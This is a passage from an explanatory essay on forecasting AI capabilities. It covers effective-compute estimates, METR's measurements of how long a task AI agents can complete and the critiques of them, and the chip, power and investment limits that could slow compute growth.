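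Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT examined the designs more closely in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, the main design before the transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold.

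The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with compute. Gundlach's team extended that trend to the size of typical notable models in 2023 and estimated that methods had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla finding about how to balance parameters and data accounted for a factor of 3.7. Together, these two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of the progress, counted in orders of magnitude. These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the compute in question.

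If they are roughly right, measured efficiency growth depends heavily on the choice of starting point. If a company trained a larger version of the same modern design each year and invented nothing, its efficiency would seem to grow 63% a year compared with an LSTM trained with the same compute, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

This weakens Aschenbrenner's sum in one respect, because he projected compute and efficiency separately. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of the MIT analysis to show that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The total is much less affected as long as compute keeps growing at its old pace, because developers still benefit from designs that work better at scale, whether or not those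 designs count as new inventions.

### The sum at other rates

The table below repeats the calculation with measured rates, given in orders of magnitude. The last column shows the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until effective compute has grown by five orders of magnitude.

| Assumption | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | Total in four years | Five reached in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
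| Compute grows only as fast as chip sales, with Patel and Han's efficiency | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 2031 |
| Measured compute, with Patel and Han's efficiency | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.6 | 2028 |
| Aschenbrenner's rates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 2028 |
| Measured compute, with Ho and colleagues' efficiency | 0.70 | 0.43 | 4.5 | 2027 |
| Measured compute, with Epoch AI's tenfold guess | 0.70 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 2026 |

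Aschenbrenner's total holds up well. Four of the five rows reach it between 2026 and 2028, even though the disputed estimates of efficiency, in orders of magnitude, span a fivefold range. Compute supplies much of the growth, and its measured rate is higher than he assumed. Only the row in which compute growth also slows gives a date in the 2030s.

The harder question is what another five orders of magnitude would do.

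### Whether school age works as a scale

According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the essay's first "leap of faith" is the claim that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-schooler. The rest of the essay uses that level as a baseline.

Some evidence counts against the baseline. *A Definition of AGI* divides human intelligence into ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts human psychological tests to AI. On a scale where a well-educated adult scores 100%, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A smart high-schooler would presumably score much closer to 100%. The models did well in areas that depend on knowledge and very badly at storing long-term memories, which even a preschooler can do. An average over such uneven abilities depends heavily on how one weights them, so 27% is not GPT-4's true level either. But it does show that a different reasonable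 choice of tests puts the same model at a very different level.

Aschenbrenner chose the school levels by looking at what had impressed people about each model. The order is sensible, since GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3 and GPT-3 was better than GPT-2. But extrapolating also requires knowing how far apart the levels are. The comparison doesn't show that the step from preschooler to high-schooler is as large as the step from high-schooler to expert researcher, or that both take the same amount of effective compute. He joked that AI was growing up three times as fast as a child, but a child also remembers what happened yesterday and learns from it, which the models did not do.

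Under scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed percentage of the avoidable loss. That percentage is about 19% with the exponent of 0.093 that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports for its modern transformer. Five orders of magnitude would then cut the avoidable loss to 34% of its original level, and five more would cut it to 12%. The second jump is the same size as the first in percentage terms but only a third as large in absolute terms. Scaling laws don't establish which of these measures corresponds better to ability at work, so they can't be used on their own to work out how much ability each jump adds.

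Aschenbrenner replied to this kind of objection with benchmark results. OpenAI had found that, with a suitable measure, scores on coding problems improved smoothly as compute grew a millionfold. He also pointed to sceptics' poor record of prediction. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, and GPT-4 got one about two months later.

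This is a good reason to expect models to keep improving, and people who ignored it have repeatedly been wrong. But it is a weaker reason to expect that a particular amount of compute will produce a particular ability. Researchers can fit a smooth curve to performance on coding problems because they can score thousands of models' answers. In 2024 no such curve existed for remote jobs, so Aschenbrenner had to judge by eye where on the scale a remote worker would be.

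Progress since then has also depended less on effective compute than his chart suggested. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index of general capability since developers began training them to reason, even though the growth of the main training phase had paused. Early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. This supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on unhobbling, but it also means that effective compute, which he could count, was not the most important part of his forecast.

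### The dated claims in December 2026

Several of the essay's smaller predictions can already be graded.

| Prediction from June 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI matches experts on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within a model generation or two | Correct: OpenAI's o3 passed the experts in December 2024 |
| AI outpaces college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | Correct for exams and mathematics, mixed for real work |
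| Models learn to reason for much longer before answering | Correct: OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 |
| AI investment reaches about $500 billion a year around 2026 and $1 trillion by 2027 | Ahead of schedule |
| OpenAI's revenue keeps doubling every six months | Slightly too fast |
| Training compute grows 100-fold from GPT-4 by the end of 2027 | On course |
| Drop-in remote worker by the end of 2027 | Still open |

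Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the investment forecast looks less extravagant than it did in 2024. Revenue has grown more slowly than he projected. OpenAI had annualised revenue of $2 billion in February 2024, and doubling every six months would have brought it to about $90 billion by the end of November 2026. The actual figure was about $50 billion, little more than half that, because revenue doubled roughly every seven months instead of every six.

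His most impressive prediction was about reasoning. He described the missing ability and suggested that a modest amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) might supply it, and within three months events proved him right. Agents can now use computers too, and they often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more. Both are large steps from GPT-4 towards a remote worker.

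He was less accurate about AI learning a job as a new employee does. Much longer inputs and better handling of memory on ARC-AGI-3 have helped. But a drop-in remote worker would have to remember months of conversations, learn a company's habits and complete projects lasting weeks with little supervision. AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies, but people there still do much of the work he expected AI to take over by the end of 2027.

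Aschenbrenner's forecast has about a year left to come true. If compute and efficiency have grown at the rates in the table's fourth row, developers had added about 4.2 orders of magnitude since GPT-4 by December 2026, close to the lower estimate for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Growth in these inputs is therefore nearly on schedule. If there is still no drop-in remote worker at the end of 2027, he will probably have overestimated what that growth would make possible.

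## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Aschenbrenner could measure what went into AI models, but not how close they were to doing a remote worker's job. Nine months later, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They rated computing tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimated each AI agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The time horizon of the leading agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when it will reach a day, a week or a month of human work.

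### Timing people and running agents

Kwa and colleagues work at METR, the evaluation group whose agent tests Aschenbrenner cited. They put together 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours.

| Time for a skilled person | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script (a file of commands) out of four file names |
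| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a simulation of molecules |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. One very slow person raises it less than they would raise an ordinary average. METR had no measured times for 21 tasks, so it used its researchers' own estimates.

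They then had AI agents, each made up of a language model and scaffolding, try each of the same tasks about eight times. A program scored each attempt, and the researchers counted it as a success if the score reached roughly human level and as a failure otherwise. Many tasks are variants of one another, so the researchers gave tasks from large families less weight, with nine related tasks counting as much as three unrelated ones.

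### From success rates to a time horizon

Agents fail more often at tasks that take people longer. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, to its successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The index bases its difficulty ratings on AI scores, but METR measures difficulty by how long people take, so its results are in minutes and hours instead of points.

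The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, at the task length where predicted success is 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Its curve then gives these success rates:

| Time for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
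| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. This gradual decline also means that the agent is still far from highly reliable, since on this curve it would succeed 99% of the time only at tasks of about 17 seconds or less.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task. Under this pattern, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be about 52 seconds. Its 80% horizon would be about a third as long as its 50% horizon, a smaller gap than Kwa and colleagues measured. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

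The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon grows by a constant percentage each year, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### What a five-hour horizon does not mean

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. This measures a task's difficulty by the time a person would need to do it, not how long the model could work unattended. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

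An AI with a 50% success rate on five-hour tasks may succeed consistently at some of them and fail consistently at others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in which group could get much more out of such an agent than one would expect from the 50% figure.

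METR's time horizons also compare AI with newcomers. The professionals METR timed had never seen the tasks before, so their times resemble those of a freelancer or someone in their first week. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on real problems from METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. By that measure, a five-hour horizon might correspond to between 17 minutes and an hour of work for an experienced employee.

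Finally, many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. The fitted line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

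Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 model from 2023 had kept repeating an action that did not work. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, did this in only 2 of 32 failures. o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though o1's failures came on harder tasks. Much of the increase in time horizon therefore seems to come from models recovering better from mistakes, which matters more as tasks get longer.

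o3 was well above the long-run line, so progress might already have been speeding up. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, who had turned Anthropic's prediction into a checkable forecast, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, was not very impressed by this. He had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by then, and it had not.

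METR revised its estimates in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* used 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. The doubling time now depended heavily on where the line started:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

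(The 196 days for the original tasks differ from the 207 in the first paper because METR had added newer models. Both fits from 2019 use the old estimates for models from before 2023.)

Part of the faster growth in the last column comes from changing the tasks. The revision lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. But the original tasks also gave shorter doubling times for later starting dates, so the revision did not create the acceleration.

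Reinforcement learning may explain much of the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speedup on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both fields, so they are well suited to training by trial and error. *METR Time Horizons*, a response to the January revision, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning is that companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their training budgets, but cannot once it is a large part.

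That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report in The Information that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months (about tenfold a year), and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

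### When the trend reaches a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in METR's January revision, so the horizon had to grow about 31-fold from there. That is just under five doublings. Counting from the model's release in late November 2025 gives these dates:

| Trend | Horizon implied for November 2026 | 50% horizon reaches a month | 80% horizon reaches a month |
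|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (196 days) | 19 hours | July 2028 | October 2029 |
| Since 2023 (131 days) | 37 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| Since 2024 (89 days) | 92 hours | February 2027 | September 2027 |

The last column assumes that the 80% horizon stays five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which adds 2.3 doublings.

The second column can be used to test the trends against what happened next. The fit from 2023 implies a horizon of 37 hours, which is close to about a working week, or 40 hours. The long-run trend gave a horizon about half as long as that, and the fit from 2024 gave one more than twice as long. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month around July 2027. The comparison is rough because "about a working week" is a round figure and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

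In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even mid-2028 now looks about a year too late.

Uncertainty about the starting point affects the projected date less than the choice of trend does. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting at the low end would move the date to January 2028, and starting at the high end would move it to April 2027. The interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives a similar range of May 2027 to February 2028. Using the trend since 2019 instead of the trend since 2024 moves the date by 17 months.

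These extrapolations assume that the trend won't change. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, also extends METR's trend line to tasks that take a working month and a working year. It gets a range of dates by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with different samples of models, but warns that the range leaves out uncertainty about METR's tasks. It describes the results as extrapolations that hold if the trend continues, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of when AI products will replace software companies.

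In 2025 METR found that constant percentage growth fitted the data much better than a straight line in hours or a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. But a good fit to past AI models is only modest evidence about later ones. Some forecasters instead assume superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

### Cotra's prediction for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had moved to METR, forecast the longest time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest measured so far was five hours, by Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by year-end. Her median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have accelerated. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

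By March, Cotra (2026) thought this was much too low, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She did not take that number literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But of the 19 tasks that take people longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. She no longer found it plausible that after ten more months of such progress agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. She now guessed the horizon would be more than 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it.

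The November update suggests that her January forecast was too low and her March correction too high. A horizon of about 40 hours is at her original 80th percentile and less than half her revised guess, with only a few weeks of the year left. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 may have been the problem. Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling every 3.6 months leads to about 95 hours by the end of December. Working backwards from 40 hours in November at the same rate gives only six or seven hours in February, which is near the bottom of METR's interval but inside it. If so, Cotra revised her forecast partly in response to measurement error. (The longer tasks in the new suite may also simply be harder for their length than the old ones were.)

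Cotra also noted that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run) and had moved a large video game to a new platform. Each project would take a person weeks or months. The instructions were unusually precise, whereas METR's tasks leave more for the agent to work out. Cotra thought that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on work with such precise instructions.

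Cotra also doubted that the time horizon means much beyond a few weeks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a team would normally split a project lasting years into parts with their own deadlines. If nearly all long projects are collections of shorter ones, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to contribute to a project of any size. Some copies of the agent would act as managers and hand out the work, while others would do it and keep careful notes.

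She thought this probably would not work completely. People on a long project benefit from understanding its purpose in ways that written instructions don't capture, and dividing a six-month project into parts that people could do without that understanding might take two months. A METR colleague suggested measuring difficulty by the time a large team would need, so that a task would not count as very hard merely because it is big. By that measure, the difference in difficulty between a task that takes one person a working week and one that takes a working month could be much smaller than the number of doublings suggests.

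### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Cotra's trouble with the 12-hour estimate is part of a wider weakness at the top of METR's scale. METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and concluded that METR needed much longer ones. The January suite had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

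Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, there is little data on the task length at which its success rate would drop to 50%. The fitted curve has to extend past the data, so results on a few tasks can move the estimated horizon by many hours. This is why the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than five times the estimate. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

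Kwa and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon will look too long, but the trend line may keep the same slope. They were therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any one model's horizon.

A reanalysis in November 2026 tested that claim. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from a handful of attempts or from someone's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons moved much more:

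- Allowing for uncertain human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR uses only the times of people who succeed, and those who fail would probably have needed longer.
- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

A 2.3-fold error is about 1.2 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, it would move the forecast date for tasks that take a working month by about five months. Even the largest of these errors therefore matters less than the choice between METR's three trends.

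The slope would be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy ones, so the newest models would have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias, which would require data on who attempted which task.

Using a different set of tasks can change the slope much more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a filtered set of SWE-bench problems, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. On their own tasks, it doubled every 143 days for models from 2024. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are guesses at how long an engineer who already knows the code would take, and they may be too short, especially for the easier problems. That would make early models look worse and growth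 look faster. Both sets of tasks show rapid exponential growth, but a forecaster who had only the SWE-bench result would have expected month-long tasks far too soon.

### An uneven scale

METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They kept the S-shaped curve but estimated from the data how difficulty changes with human time, assuming the same shape for every system. They repeatedly fitted the curves to part of the data and predicted the rest, and their version predicted success better than METR's.

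Over most of the scale, tasks that took humans longer were steadily harder for AI, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could do three-minute tasks therefore needed only a little more ability to do 30-minute tasks, but much more to get from 30 minutes to five hours. Both steps look the same size on METR's chart because both are tenfold increases in task length.

GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, which is inside the flat stretch, so a small change in its scores could move its horizon a lot. This may help explain why METR's January revision cut one estimate by more than half. The trends that start in 2023 and 2024 include the years when models crossed this stretch, so they may overstate how fast ability was growing. If they do, extending them to tasks that take a working month would give dates that are too early.

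Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and growth beyond 30 minutes has also been fast. In METR's January estimates, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 113 days, all above the flat stretch. Two models with wide intervals are weak evidence, but this doubling time is close to the 3.6 months that METR reported in November. The uneven scale is therefore a good reason to distrust comparisons between the models of 2023 and 2024, but a weaker reason to expect a slowdown now. There may also be another flat or steep stretch between a week and a month, where METR has few measured human times.

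### Self-contained tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, need no knowledge of a particular workplace and are scored automatically. Remote jobs are rarely like this. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work messier, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They had particular trouble when they got no feedback on whether they were on the right track, or when they had to look for information.

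Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argued that METR should have led with its result on the messier half of the tasks that take at least a minute. These tasks were the most like real work, and no model succeeded on them more than 30% of the time. A chart showing only that half would have attracted much less attention.

Kwa and colleagues reply that success rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. Transformer's criticism is therefore strong if the horizon is read as a description of what agents could do in 2025, but weaker against a forecast, because a fixed handicap delays the date without stopping progress. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, and METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on tests.

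The same reasoning applies to other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, starting from different levels, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Suppose the horizon for some part of a remote job is 100 times shorter than for software, or 6.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, that part of the job would reach any given horizon two years after software does. At the long-run rate, it would take about three and a half years.

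These delays assume that the other work improves as fast as software. Epoch AI warned that its measured speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. If such tasks improved at the old rate of one doubling every seven months while software kept its faster rate, the gap would widen every year. A drop-in remote worker needs to handle nearly all of a job, so its arrival depends more on the slowest of these trends than on the software trend, which METR has measured best.

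### Tasks that need judgement

For its November update, METR gave models some tasks with no automatic test of success. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. OpenAI reported a similar gap in performance between METR's original tasks and work assigned by OpenAI employees.

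Even so, the models were improving. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is a little hard to reconcile with the verdict that none of the designs was useful, but perhaps a design can pass without being one that a researcher would choose to run.

METR chose these tasks because they resemble parts of AI research that depend on knowing what is worth doing. They also matter for other remote jobs, since managers and analysts often have to decide which problem to work on before anyone can measure how long it takes to solve. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist often sceptical of claims about rapid AI progress, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

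Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in one year is real progress, but it does not give a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters can estimate when AI will complete month-long software tasks (around mid-to-late 2027 if the recent trend continues), but they have no comparable trend to extrapolate for work that depends on judgement.

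## What happens to the forecasts if computing power grows more slowly

Forecasters can extend METR's trend line using only release dates and time horizons, but those horizons grew while developers were multiplying their computing power every year, which they can't do forever. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses OpenAI's spending plans to estimate that slower growth in computing power would delay agents with a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by seven years compared with the trend.

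### Why the horizon would slow in step with compute

Their model has two equations. In the first, an agent's 50% horizon depends on effective compute (training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A):

horizon = constant × (A × C)^γ

The second describes research. E is the compute a company spends on experiments:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

More experiments speed up research, and dividing by A^β allows for ideas becoming harder to find as methods improve.

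If E grows steadily, research speeds up when A^β grows more slowly than E^λ and slows down when A^β grows faster. A's growth rate therefore settles at λ ÷ β times E's. While compute is growing quickly, half of any gap between A's growth rate and that level closes within months.

Now suppose the company divides its research compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions, so that E and C both grow at rate g. Effective compute then grows at g × (1 + λ ÷ β), and

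growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. A seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. A 32-fold increase, which is five doublings, then takes almost six years instead of three. (Halving a growth rate turns fourfold growth a year into twofold growth.)

If computing power grows more slowly, training runs grow less and researchers also find fewer efficiency improvements. Cotra and Aschenbrenner projected efficiency separately from compute, so in their calculations a slowdown would affect only the growth of training runs.

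The result depends on γ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues inferred that it does because horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in their model can happen only if γ is constant. At OpenAI the two rates were nearly equal, so as a rule of thumb, the horizon doubles whenever research compute doubles.

They also checked γ on two families of public models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same methods but differ in training compute. A single γ of about 0.45 fitted both families fairly well across four orders of magnitude. At that value, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer if methods stay the same.

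This support is limited because Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and because the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. Adjusting for how each developer balanced model size against training data removed only part of the levelling off.

### The delays under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 pace. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows.

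If computing power grows more slowly, the forecast for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. Longer horizons and higher reliability are delayed further, because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown begins.

A simpler path with a single abrupt slowdown gives nearly the same delays as the paper's gradual one. For example, the horizon might double every seven months until January 2028 and then grow at a third of that rate, which corresponds to compute growing about 50% a year. If the old trend would have reached a one-month horizon at the end of 2029, the slower trend would reach it about four years later, at the end of 2033.

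| Horizon | Years still needed in January 2028 at the old rate | Years needed at a third of it | Delay | Delay in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, 50% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 years | 2 years |
| One month, 50% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| One month, 80% | 3.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 years | 7 years |

When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, to allow for the levelling off, the delay for a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

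### Chips, memory and power

In *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. The largest model would then need about 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest of 2025. The computers to train it would cost about $200 billion and draw about 10 gigawatts, which only the largest power plants can produce. Epoch AI found no clear obstacle in power, chips, data or money before 2030, though it considered investment the biggest uncertainty.

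Developers can ease the power problem by spreading a training run over several sites or generating their own electricity. So far they have found enough power to keep expanding. The record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Chip supply is a tighter limit. *AI in 2030* projected that the world's stock of leading AI chips would grow only 2.3-fold a year. Training runs could grow faster than that because each one used only about 2.5% of the stock. If training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, a single run would need the whole stock after five or six years, and any one company would reach its own limit sooner.

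AI companies' total compute also can't grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply.

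Epoch AI sees signs that the 2.5-fold yearly growth in new supply is slowing, but they are not statistically significant. Europe 2031's more pessimistic *Compute Forecast* projects that growth in the world's AI compute will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest circuits onto chips. If the horizon doubles each time compute does, it would double every nine months with 2.5-fold yearly growth and about every three years with 1.25-fold growth.

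AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix, which makes this memory, expects the memory shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Howell (2026) also warns of possible overcapacity later in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand cautiously.

### Money and time

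The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, a further rise of about 60%. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes part of the increase to higher component prices. Chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, so the 2027 spending would buy roughly twice as much new computing power as in 2026, or less if component prices keep rising.

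The companies are also running out of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of the largest American ones would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is about equal to its annualised revenue in November.

Once the leading AI companies use most of the world's chips, their compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if total AI investment more than doubles annually. Investment would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8% of today's world economy. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Without that acceleration, it still expects some progress, since flat spending would add chips every year.

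Bigger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| What the company needs | Investment | Time before it can use the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
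| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

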